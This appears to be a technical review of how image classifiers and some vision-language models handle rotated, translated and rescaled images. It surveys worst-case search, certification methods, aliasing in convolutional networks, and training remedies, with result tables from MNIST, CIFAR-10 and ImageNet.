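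In the harder task, the models judged whether one picture was a rotation of the other. Half the pairs were true rotations, so guessing would score 50%. On photographs, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7% and the Qwen models between 50% and 78%. On handwritten English letters turned by 10° to 90°, GPT-5.2 fell to 67.8% and Gemini to 68.3%. Nearly all of Gemini's mistakes on the letters were missed rotations. It recognised only 37% of the true rotations but correctly rejected 99.6% of the false ones. Nine people who tried 60 pairs of characters, some from unfamiliar scripts, made no mistakes and averaged less than three seconds per pair.

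The wording of the question can change the result. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between two statements, one Qwen model's accuracy on printed letters rose from 53% to 90%, while Gemini did slightly worse. Some of the low scores therefore reflect a tendency to answer "no", though with less familiar scripts the Qwen model's gain came with many false alarms.

Failing this task is also different from failing to classify, because the task requires a model to keep track of rotation, while an invariant classifier's output carries no information about it. In Qiu and colleagues' tests of the image-reading components, DINOv2's features changed most as a character turned, and a simple classifier could identify the angle from them most accurately, getting 93% right among nine possible angles. SigLIP's features changed less, and the same method got 78% right.

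Their scale test is closer to ordinary classification. The models saw a full-size character beside one shrunk to between 10% and 90% of its size, and had to judge whether the two were the same character. All six were at least 95% accurate on handwritten English letters. On Omniglot, a collection of 50 scripts that includes rare and invented ones, they scored between 74% and 83%. The change in size evidently caused few errors on familiar letters, so these models would probably have little trouble with a digit at half size.

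That is inferred from tests on letters. None of these vision-language tests used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and there seem to be no published accuracies for current vision-language models on rotated, moved or zoomed images from either dataset. Such a test would take few resources to run, provided each question showed the transformed image without the upright one.

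## Accuracy under the worst transformation

A network that reads a digit correctly at one random angle may misread it at another. Worst-case accuracy is the share of images with no such mistake anywhere in an allowed range of transformations. For a rotation by θ and a translation by δu and δv pixels, it is

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i min over (δu, δv, θ) of 1[f(T(x_i; δu, δv, θ)) = y_i]

T produces the transformed image, N is the number of test images, and the bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. One wrong answer anywhere in the range makes the minimum 0 for that image.

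To look for a wrong answer, Engstrom and colleagues try to solve a maximisation problem for each image:

max over δu, δv, θ of L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y), with |θ| ≤ 30° and |δu|, |δv| ≤ 3 pixels

The loss L is a proxy for misclassification. If L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, then with ten classes the network is always wrong when the loss is above ln 10 (about 2.3) and always right when it is below ln 2 (about 0.7). Between those values, it can be either right or wrong.

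### The smallest change that fools a classifier

As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, the first evidence that small rotations and translations can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*. Instead of fixing a range, Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's answer. They gave each image an invariance score:

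Δ(x) = min over τ of d(e, τ) / ‖x‖, subject to f(x_τ) ≠ f(x)

Here τ is a transformation, x_τ is the transformed image, e is the identity transformation, and ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the image's pixel values. A high score means that only a large transformation changes the classifier's answer. The score compares the classifier's answers on the transformed and original images, so it doesn't need correct labels.

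Ordinary pixel distance would be a poor choice for d, because it stops growing once a moved object no longer overlaps its old position. Fawzi and Frossard instead split the transformation into many small steps, add up the pixel distances between them, and take the route with the smallest total. Moving a thin line by ten pixels then counts for about ten times as much as moving it by one. Their program searches a grid of transformations in order of distance from the unchanged image and stops at the first one that changes the classifier's answer.

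Two classifiers with similar test accuracy can differ in how far an image has to move before they fail. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier built on fixed, hand-designed filters had almost the same test error, 0.7% and 0.8%, but the second tolerated larger translations, scoring 2.1 against 1.7. A linear classifier with an error of 8.4% scored 0.8. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance scores a good deal.

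Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. For photographs with average or below-average scores, a person could hardly see the change that fooled the three-layer network. The grid was fairly coarse, with steps of 9° and half a pixel, so an even smaller change might sometimes have been enough.

### Searching a fixed range

The invariance score is hard to translate into a statement about tilted photographs. Engstrom and colleagues used a fixed range, which is easier to interpret, and counted how many images survive it. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks, a deeper convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They searched the range in three ways:

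- Grid search tries all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 5 × 5 translations.
- Worst-of-ten draws ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps in whichever direction raises the loss fastest.

Gradient search needs access to the network's weights. The other two need only its answers.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the grid supplying the worst case. "Pixel-trained" networks went through adversarial training against small ℓ∞ changes.

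| Network | Untouched | Random rotation | Worst rotation | Random translation | Worst translation | Random, both | Worst, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 95.68 | 70.98 | 98.61 | 89.80 | 94.23 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 98.65 | 95.27 | 72.03 | 93.72 | 34.13 | 88.02 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 75.36 | 24.71 | 88.54 | 66.17 | 60.93 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 80.21 | 62.85 | 20.98 | 78.15 | 59.02 | 58.33 | 6.02 |
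| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 67.90 | 44.98 | 73.24 | 60.42 | 63.39 | 31.42 |

The standard MNIST network's accuracy falls from 99.31% on untransformed digits to 26.02% in the worst case, and the standard CIFAR-10 network's falls from 92.62% to 2.80%. Random transformations lower the MNIST network's accuracy by only about five percentage points, so average-case accuracy alone would make it look fairly robust.

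Testing rotation and translation separately also misses much of the problem. On MNIST, the worst translation lowers the standard network's accuracy by 9.5 points and the worst rotation lowers it by 28.3, but the worst combination lowers it by 73.3. The separate tests account for at most 37.8 points, even if no digit fails both. So the network classifies at least 35% of the test digits correctly under every rotation alone and every translation alone on the grid, but misclassifies them under some combination of the two.

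On CIFAR-10, rotation lowers accuracy more than translation does. The worst translation lowers the standard network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, even though it was trained with random cropping, which shifts each photograph by a random amount. Without random cropping, worst-case accuracy under translation is 46.07% instead of 66.17%.

Newer networks can have the same weakness. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) searched a grid of whole-pixel translations on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for a small vision transformer and from 82.0% to 70.9% for a larger one. The translations were cyclic, so cropping can't explain the loss. Versions redesigned to respond consistently to translation lost less than one percentage point each.

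### Average case against worst case

A simple calculation shows how failures are spread over images. The standard CIFAR-10 network is right 60.93% of the time under one random transformation. If every image had the same chance of failure on every draw, the share of images that survive ten draws would be

0.6093¹⁰ ≈ 0.007, or about 0.7%

The actual share was 20.13%, almost thirty times as high, so some photographs must fail under many transformations and others under few.

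The next table repeats the calculation for the other networks, again in per cent.

| Network | One random draw | Ten draws, if independent | Ten draws, observed | Gradient search | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 94.23 | 55.2 | 73.32 | 79.84 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, pixel-trained | 88.02 | 27.9 | 51.18 | 81.23 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60.93 | 0.7 | 20.13 | 62.69 | 2.80 |
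| CIFAR-10, pixel-trained | 58.33 | 0.5 | 19.38 | 33.24 | 6.02 |
| ImageNet, standard | 63.39 | 1.0 | 47.83 | 63.12 | 31.42 |

Clustering is strongest on ImageNet, where nearly half the photographs survive ten draws and independence would predict 1%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 20% when the search tries ten random transformations of each image to 3% when it covers the full grid. The images that make up the difference fail under only a small share of the transformations, so ten random draws often miss the failures. For example, an image that is misclassified for 1% of the transformations has a 90% chance of surviving ten random tries, but a grid search is almost certain to catch it.

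Engstrom and colleagues counted how many points on a grid of transformations fool the network on each MNIST image. Only about a tenth of the correctly read digits failed at a fifth or more of the points. Most of the others failed at a smaller share, which is how a network can be 94% accurate on average and 26% accurate in the worst case.

Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the angles that fool the network for a sample of images. They found separate bands of failures with correct answers between them, rather than a single range such as everything beyond 20°. The network can therefore be right about an image at 10° and 14° but wrong at 12°.

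### Why gradient search fails

Gradient search is the standard tool for finding adversarial examples made of small pixel changes, and it works well for them. When used to choose rotations and translations of CIFAR-10 images, it left 62.69% accuracy, making it no more effective than a single random draw. Taking the worst of ten random draws left 20.13%.

A search that follows the slope of the loss can miss the worst transformation because the loss has many local peaks as the three parameters vary, most of them low. Suppose a photograph's loss has a small peak at 8° and a much higher one at −22°. A search that starts at 5° climbs to 8° and stays there, where the network still gives the right answer. The MNIST network's loss has fewer small peaks, but it has large, nearly flat regions where the search hardly moves.

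Pixel attacks rarely have this problem. An attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and in earlier experiments the peaks had similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches. A search over only three numbers has few ways to get past a small peak, but an exhaustive search becomes practical. The grid requires 775 images, whereas trying just two values for each of the 3,072 pixel numbers would require 2³⁰⁷².

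Results from methods that follow gradients need caution, because a method that gets stuck will make a network look more robust than it is. ManiFool, the method in *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017), follows the gradient towards the point where the classifier's answer changes, and after each step returns to the set of images that a transformation can produce. Engstrom and colleagues point out that nobody knows how close its results come to those of an exhaustive search.

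### Resistance to pixel changes doesn't carry over

The MNIST network trained against small pixel changes has a worst-case accuracy of 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the standard network. The two networks score about the same under the worst rotation, so rotation doesn't explain the gap. Under the worst translation, the pixel-trained network gets 34.13% and the standard one 89.80%. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-trained network does slightly better in the worst case, 6.02% against 2.80%, but its accuracy on untouched photographs is 12 points lower.

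Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, offer an explanation based on a simplified problem. Each input is a grid of numbers in which one number is a strong clue to the class and the rest are very weak clues. A small change to every number can cancel the weak clues but barely affects the strong one, so a classifier that resists noise has to rely on the strong clue. A rotation or translation can move the strong clue and hide it among the weak ones, so a classifier that resists movement has to ignore the places where the strong clue might be.

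No classifier can do both. If the strong clue can move to any of N positions, the error rate, averaged over the two kinds of attack, is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N)

where guessing would give 1/2. Moves of up to three pixels each way give N = 49. Real images aren't as extreme as this. When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against more than one kind of attack, the error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than for networks trained against a single kind. That is a real cost, but a long way from guessing.

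Engstrom and colleagues applied pixel attacks on top of rotations and translations, and accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the separate losses. Their attacker could use the full allowance of both kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh ran a stricter comparison in which the attacker splits one allowance, for example using half the permitted noise and half the permitted movement. They proved that the mixture is still stronger than either attack alone for certain linear classifiers in their simplified problem, and found the same with neural networks on real images.

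### Proving that no transformation in a range fools a network

A grid search can find angles at which a network fails, but it can't rule out failures at the infinitely many angles between grid points. The worst-case accuracy it measures is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and adding grid points can lower it but not raise it. Certification proves that the answer stays correct over a whole range of angles.

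The difficulty is that pixel values change in a complicated way as an image turns. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls the task intrinsically much harder than proving robustness to small pixel changes. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a system called DeepG that handles it in four steps:

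1. Split the range of angles into short pieces.
2. For each pixel, compute the value at a few sampled angles in the piece, then fit one straight line below those values and another above them.
3. Calculate how far the true value could stray beyond the lines between the samples, using a limit on how fast it can change, and shift the lines outwards by that much.
4. Pass the lines through the network layer by layer to get the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. If the correct class still wins, the proof holds for every angle in the piece.

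In one example, a pixel of a rotated digit has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ. Between the samples, the true value could fall up to 0.08 below that line. Subtracting this and the calculation's tolerance of 0.02 gives the final lower line, 0.97 − 0.90φ.

An older method gives each pixel a single fixed range for the whole piece of the angle range, here from about 0.3 to 1. The proof must then cover every combination of pixel values within these ranges, including many that no rotation could produce. DeepG instead bounds each pixel with sloping lines, which tie all the pixels to the same angle and exclude most of those impossible images. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, the older method proved robustness for 7.1% of the correctly classified digits and DeepG for 87.8%. For rotations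 of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the figures were 28.4% and 87.8%.

A network may classify an image correctly under every allowed transformation even if a verifier can't prove it. Balunović and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained MNIST network on translations of up to two pixels. Randomly chosen translations caused mistakes on 52% of the digits, and their verifier, DeepG, proved 12% safe, which leaves about 36% undecided. For a network trained on translated digits and on pixel attacks, DeepG proved 77% safe and random translations caused mistakes on 1%.

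Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use a different approach called randomised smoothing, which replaces the network's answer with a vote. For translation, the program makes many copies of an image, moves each one by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. Moving the original a little changes the mix of copies only a little, so a large majority can't flip. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, the result holds for every move up to

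r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 3 pixels and p = 0.99, for example, r is 3 × 2.33, or about 7 pixels.

This argument requires two moves in a row to equal one longer move, which fails for rotation because rotating twice also interpolates twice. Li and colleagues instead sample several hundred closely spaced angles. At each one, a vote over copies of the image with added pixel noise shows that the answer survives any pixel change up to a distance R. They also calculate M, the largest pixel distance between any angle in the range and the nearest sampled one. If M is smaller than R, the answer holds for the whole range. The angles must be closely spaced because pixel robustness is of little use against a single 10° rotation but is enough to cover a small fraction of a degree.

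The smoothed guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image, and it applies to the vote, not to the original network. Vote-based proofs also require a large number of predictions per image.

The table compares certified accuracies for rotation as a share of all test images. Balunović and colleagues report theirs as a share of correctly classified images, so their figures have been converted.

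| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues | 87.0% within ±30° | 62.5% within ±10° | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | 97.4% within ±50° | 70.6% within ±10°, 63.6% within ±30° | 500 |
| Yang and colleagues | 94.2% within ±30° | 63.2% within ±10° | 10,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 98.0% within ±30° | 65.0% within ±10° | 100 |

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made a proof program fast enough to use during training, so that the network learns to be easy to certify. The figures for their method come from a comparison in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), which also presents Super-DeepG, the newest system in the table. Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's slow step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For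 30° rotations on MNIST, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4.

The speed matters because it allows shorter pieces. With 6° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST digits. With 1° pieces, it certified 98%, every digit the network classified correctly. Because there were only 98 such digits, the true share of correctly classified digits that can be certified could still be a few points below 100%. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10°, 74% of the images were classified correctly and 65% were certified.

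The certified networks in Balunović and colleagues' main comparison are small, with three or four convolutional layers, and they classify roughly 70% to 75% of unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. DINOv2, a large pretrained model, reached 97% on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 photographs in 2026, but without a proven guarantee. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) checked larger models, benchmarking popular ImageNet classifiers on rotation, translation and scaling combined. Proofs become much weaker as the task gets harder. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5°, using a network without special training.

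### Whether a worst-case search is still natural

Rotation and translation are called natural partly because nobody chooses them to fool a particular model. A worst-case search does choose them that way, using the model's mistakes to pick the transformation. A badly held camera could still produce each image the search finds, but a single photograph is unlikely to have exactly that tilt and offset.

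For that person, average-case accuracy is the better guide if real tilts are spread roughly like the random draws. In the 2.80% figure, a photograph that fails at one of the 775 grid points counts the same as one that fails at half of them. The figure also depends on the number of points, so a worst-case accuracy means little without a description of the search.

Worst-case tests make more sense where a system gets several views of the same thing. This can happen without an attacker, as when a camera films a passing object or a person keeps photographing a form until an app accepts it. Worst-of-ten is a rough model of these cases, although neighbouring video frames differ less than random draws do. It is also a realistic model of an attacker, who could tilt a sign or a document by hand and wouldn't need the network's weights. Ten tries were enough to lower the standard CIFAR-10 network's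 accuracy from 61% to 20%.

A certificate proves that a classifier's answer stays the same across a range of transformations, but that range can include some so large that a person might not be able to name the object. Li and colleagues certify 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images for translations of up to 20 pixels, filling the gap with a mirror image. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so a sideways move of 20 pixels leaves less than two fifths of the original in view.

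Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, object that certificates for rotation or scaling cover only transformations listed in advance. To capture natural variation from the data instead, they find 500 similar images for each test image and add random noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. For recognising smiles in photographs of faces, certified accuracy at a noise setting of 0.5 was 92%, against 45% with ordinary noise. Part of that gap probably arises because their method adds less noise overall at the same setting.

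Their experiments didn't include MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the approach would probably help little with moved digits. Every MNIST training digit is centred, so an image's neighbours hardly differ in position, and a guarantee built from them would cover very little translation. Researchers move the digits to get images that the training data lack, so they have to choose the range of movement themselves.

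## Why classifiers fail and what repairs them

Convolutional networks often fail to recognise an object when its position in the frame changes, even though convolution is equivariant to translation. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives two reasons. Most networks skip positions between layers, which breaks the equivariance. Networks also learn to ignore small movements only in pictures like the ones they trained on, and people tend to frame their photographs in similar ways.

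### How often a single pixel matters

Azulay and Weiss began by measuring how common the problem is. They took six networks already trained on ImageNet, three from the Keras library and three from PyTorch, and showed each one 1,000 photographs. From each photograph they made two images that differ by one pixel in position or size, and counted how often the network's top answer changed. They made the pairs in four ways:

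- Crop: cut a random square out of the photograph, resize it to 224 × 224 pixels, then do the same with the square moved one pixel diagonally.
- Black frame: shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, put it at a random spot in a black 224 × 224 frame, then move it by one pixel.
- Filled frame: do the same, but fill the frame with averages of nearby pixels instead of black.
- Size: keep the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

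People can't see the difference between the two images in a pair, but the PyTorch networks changed their top answer in 6% to 7% of the cropped pairs and 18% to 20% of the black-frame pairs. The Keras version of ResNet-50 did worse, at 14% and 29%.

These are average-case figures, since the moves aren't chosen to do harm. Some changed answers may also be switches from wrong to right. To check that the changes weren't just near-ties between two classes, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. In the black frame, it changed by 6 to 9 percentage points on average for the PyTorch networks.

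Azulay and Weiss accept the objection that the networks never trained on small photographs in black frames. They distinguish full invariance, where the output stays the same when any pattern is moved, from partial invariance, where it stays the same only for patterns like those in training. Their results rule out full invariance.

### Skipping positions between layers

A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 records a response at only every second position in each direction, which cuts the responses to a quarter and saves a lot of computing. Networks subsample like this several times. Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor for one of their networks, InceptionResNetV2, at 60, so they expect exact invariance only when the image moves by a multiple of 60 pixels in both directions, which is one in 3,600 whole-pixel moves.

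Translation would be easy to handle if networks skipped no positions. Many networks end with global pooling, which adds up each filter's responses over the whole image. Without skipping, the responses move with the object, so their sum stays the same as long as nothing leaves the frame. A stride of 2 skips every other position, so a filter that responds only when a part is exactly in its centre may respond when the part lies on an even pixel but not when it lies on an odd one.

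Skipping does no harm if the responses vary smoothly enough. The sampling theorem gives the condition: there must be at least two samples for each cycle of the highest frequency in the signal. The response r at any position x then follows from the responses at the kept positions x_i,

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding this up over all positions gives

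Σ_x r(x) = K Σ_i r(x_i)

where K is a constant. The sum over the kept positions is then a fixed share of the full sum, which movement doesn't change. If the responses vary too sharply, this no longer holds, and the sum depends on where the object falls on the grid. This is aliasing, the same effect that can break a thin pen stroke when an image shrinks.

Two experiments support the explanation. Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the outputs of layers at different depths. A one-pixel shift changed these classifiers' answers less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones, which come after more skipping. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found even clearer evidence on MNIST. As they moved the digits, a small network's accuracy rose and fell regularly, peaking when the shift was a multiple of the pooling window's size (2, 3 or 4 pixels).

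### Blurring first

The usual remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before skipping positions. Zhang (2019) built this into networks by splitting pooling into two steps, first taking the maximum at every position and then blurring with a stride of 2.

Azulay and Weiss use a signal of seven numbers to show why this can fail. The signal has a single spike, at position 4 in one version and position 3 in the other. The blur has weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1.

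| Step | Spike at 4 | Sum | Spike at 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Every second value kept | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| After a ReLU with a bias of 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

With the blur, the sums are still equal after half the values are dropped. Without it, the kept values would add up to 0 for one signal and 1 for the other. The ReLU, a function that networks apply after most filters and that replaces low values with zero, makes the blurred signals' sums differ. Here it removes both 4s and keeps the 6. (A standard ReLU would also subtract the 5 and turn the 6 into a 1, but the sums would still differ.) Blurring therefore can't guarantee invariance, because the outcome depends on the weights and thresholds that the network learns.

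Azulay and Weiss report that Zhang's change made networks trained on CIFAR-10 much more stable but helped much less on ImageNet. When they placed a small photograph in a frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of ImageNet networks with the added blur about 15% of the time.

Where the blur goes also matters. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) object that Zhang's blur comes straight after the ReLU and removes fine detail too early. They blur only where the network skips positions and its own filters can't learn to blur. For example, a 1 × 1 filter can't average neighbouring values, but a 7 × 7 filter can. Together with data augmentation, this gave a ResNet-50 an accuracy of 78.8% on ordinary ImageNet photos and improved its accuracy on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that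 aliasing hurts networks in general, but it doesn't show whether the method helps with moved objects, which ImageNet-C leaves out.

### Removing the skips, or the dependence on position

Removing the skips altogether does make a network invariant to translation. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks of an older design on CIFAR-10, one with skips and one without, and both were about 80% accurate. The one without skips gave the same answer after every one-pixel move, even for photographs shrunk to sizes absent from its training data.

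This takes more computation because each layer has to keep a response for every pixel position, of which there are 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 photograph and 50,176 in one of 224 × 224 pixels. Azulay and Weiss thought this impractical for large images. Michaeli and Soudry's redesigned vision transformers have since come close to the same result with a different method.

In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used global average pooling to replace or bypass the large final layers of VGG-16, an older network. Those layers give each position a separate weight, so they are sensitive to where an object is. On 160 ImageNet classes, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, the original network was on average 9 points less accurate on shifted images than on centred ones. Two of the new versions lost 5 and 6 points. Their mean accuracy was 63.6% and 66.4%, against 64% for the original, and the second version had 82,080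 weights to train instead of 5.2 million.

The remaining loss still showed the regular pattern caused by the pooling windows. The change isn't meant to help with rotation or scale, since averaging over positions addresses neither. In the control tests, all versions lost accuracy steadily as the rotation angle rose from 0° to 20°.

The MNIST network that Engstrom and colleagues tested also ended in global average pooling, which may partly explain why the worst translation lowered its accuracy by only 9.5 points.

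### How people frame photographs

Random cropping during training should in principle encourage a network to learn smooth filters that avoid aliasing, because the network is as likely to get a photograph as the same photograph moved by one pixel. Azulay and Weiss argue that training rewards invariance only for the training images, which are much alike. Nearly all of ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, show the dog's face close up and in the centre.

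The first of two tests varied the size of the photograph inside the frame. At about 220 pixels, close to the networks' input size, a one-pixel change altered the classification about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate was about 30% for the more modern networks.

They then used the features of a ResNet-50 to score how similar each test photograph was to its ten closest training photographs. The answer almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed in nearly 30% of cases for the least typical ones, even though the test used the same kind of cropping as the training. Networks with Zhang's blur showed the same pattern, and their answers changed in up to 20% of cases for unusual photographs.

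MNIST's centred digits are an extreme case of uniform framing. For rotation too, framing probably matters more than skipping. Convolution isn't equivariant to rotation even at a stride of 1, so an ordinary network has to learn about tilted objects from examples, and upright digits and trucks provide very few. This extends Azulay and Weiss's argument to rotation, which they didn't test.

### Training on transformed images

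If the training images are too alike, adding transformed copies should help. Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on photographs shrunk and moved within a black frame, and one on photographs enlarged and cropped. Each kind of augmentation reduced sensitivity mainly within the range it covered. Mu and Gilmer's retraining on MNIST-C had similar results, apart from the large gain on translated digits.

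Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of training on rotated and translated images. Random augmentation applies one random transformation to each training image. Worst-of-ten training runs the worst-of-ten search on each training image and trains on the transformation it finds. This approximates adversarial training with less computation. It makes training about six times slower, whereas searching the whole grid for every image would take hundreds of times as long.

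They also tried voting, which needs no change to training. The program makes several copies of a test image, randomly rotates each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the image size, and returns the classifier's most common answer.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The worst case comes from the full grid of rotations and translations.

| Training | MNIST, worst | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst | CIFAR-10, worst with vote | ImageNet, worst |
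|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 2.80 | 7.85 | 31.42 |
| Random, up to 30° | 95.79 | 90.02 | 90.92 | 58.90 | 69.65 | 32.90 |
| Random, up to 40° | 96.95 | 88.83 | 91.18 | 61.69 | 76.54 | 33.86 |
| Worst of ten, up to 30° | 97.32 | 91.34 | 92.35 | 69.17 | 77.33 | 52.76 |
| Worst of ten, up to 40° | 97.88 | 91.00 | 92.11 | 71.15 | 81.52 | 50.23 |

Random augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it restores almost all of the average-case accuracy, but about a third of the photographs the network normally gets right are still misclassified under at least one transformation on the grid. Cropping explains only a little of this, since placing the images on a larger black canvas raised worst-case accuracy from 58.90% to 63.64%.

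On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy on untouched photographs from 75.96% to 65.96% and raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points. Worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without lowering accuracy on untouched photographs. Choosing hard examples is therefore worth the extra computing on photographs, though on MNIST it adds only one or two points.

Voting works well only for networks already trained on transformed images. It cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on untouched photographs from 92.62% to 80.37%, because it replaced upright pictures, like those the network was trained on, with tilted ones. For the standard MNIST network it lowered even the worst-case accuracy, from 26.02% to 18.80%. Voting helped the networks trained on the wider range most, because an image that an attacker has turned by 30° can be turned by a further 15° in the vote,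 so the network has to handle angles of up to 45°.

The best result on CIFAR-10, 81.52%, came from combining worst-of-ten training on the wider range with a vote. The test used the same kinds of transformations as the training, so this figure doesn't show how well the network would handle zoom or shear.

### Building rotation into the network

Equivariant networks build the symmetry into their filters. The group-equivariant network (G-CNN) applies every filter in four orientations and records which orientation produced each response. Rotating the image by a quarter-turn then rearranges the responses predictably. The harmonic network (H-Net) covers any angle by using filters built from circular harmonics.

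Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared these designs with ordinary networks that had the same number of weights, using rotations of up to 10° and translations of up to 3 pixels. Their attack success rate is the share of transformations that cause a misclassification, averaged over the images the network classifies correctly when unaltered, so it is closer to average-case error than to worst-case error.

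| Attack success rate (%) | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, H-Net | MNIST, G-CNN | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, G-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and translation | 6.2 | 20.5 | 3.4 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| Rotation only | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 77.9 | 52.1 |
| Translation only | 2.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 88.8 | 66.5 |

The G-CNN did better than the ordinary network on both datasets and had a lower error on untouched images (6.1% against 8.9% on CIFAR-10). The H-Net, which is designed to handle rotation by any angle, did worse than the ordinary network even on pure rotation, so building in a symmetry evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to that transformation in practice. None of the designs helped against two standard pixel attacks, which fooled nearly every network completely.

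The CIFAR-10 failure rates look suspiciously high. Engstrom and colleagues' network, trained without random cropping, was still 54.64% accurate under random transformations with three times the range of angles, while Dumont and colleagues' ordinary network failed almost 90% of the time. Dumont and colleagues also report that their network hardly ever failed on birds, and infer that its features for birds barely change when the picture moves. But a network that called almost every transformed picture a bird would also get birds right and fail on about 90% of all pictures. If that is what happened, the gap between the two CIFAR-10 networks may be a poor measure of how much equivariance helps.

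The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where another rotation-equivariant design lowered the success rate of combined attacks from 6.8% to 5.7% but raised that of translation-only attacks from 3.4% to 4.3%.

### Geometric and pixel robustness

Networks trained to withstand pixel perturbations are no more robust to rotation and translation than ordinary networks, and are often less robust. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) argue in *You can't have it all* that improving either kind of robustness reduces the other.

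Part of their case is a theorem about a simplified problem. Each input has one number x₀ that matches the label with probability p, and d further numbers that each carry a weak clue. A "rotation" shifts the d numbers round in a circle by a multiple of m places and leaves x₀ alone. Suppose that a classifier is right with probability at least 1 − η under every pixel change of up to 4/√d. Its accuracy under random rotations then lies between

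(1 − m/d)(1 − η) and 1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p))

As η approaches 0 and p approaches 1/2, both limits approach 1 − m/d. For half-turns (m = d/2), this limit is 50%, the same as guessing between two classes.

However, no classifier can reach that limit. The proof shows that accuracy on unchanged data is at most ηp/(1 − p). That accuracy must also be at least 1 − η, because leaving the data unchanged is one of the permitted attacks. Together, these bounds require η to be at least 1 − p, so η can't approach 0 while p approaches 1/2. A classifier that looks only at x₀ is right with probability p under either pixel changes or rotations (for d above 16), so it doesn't trade one kind of robustness for the other. The theorem therefore does little to establish the trade-off, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

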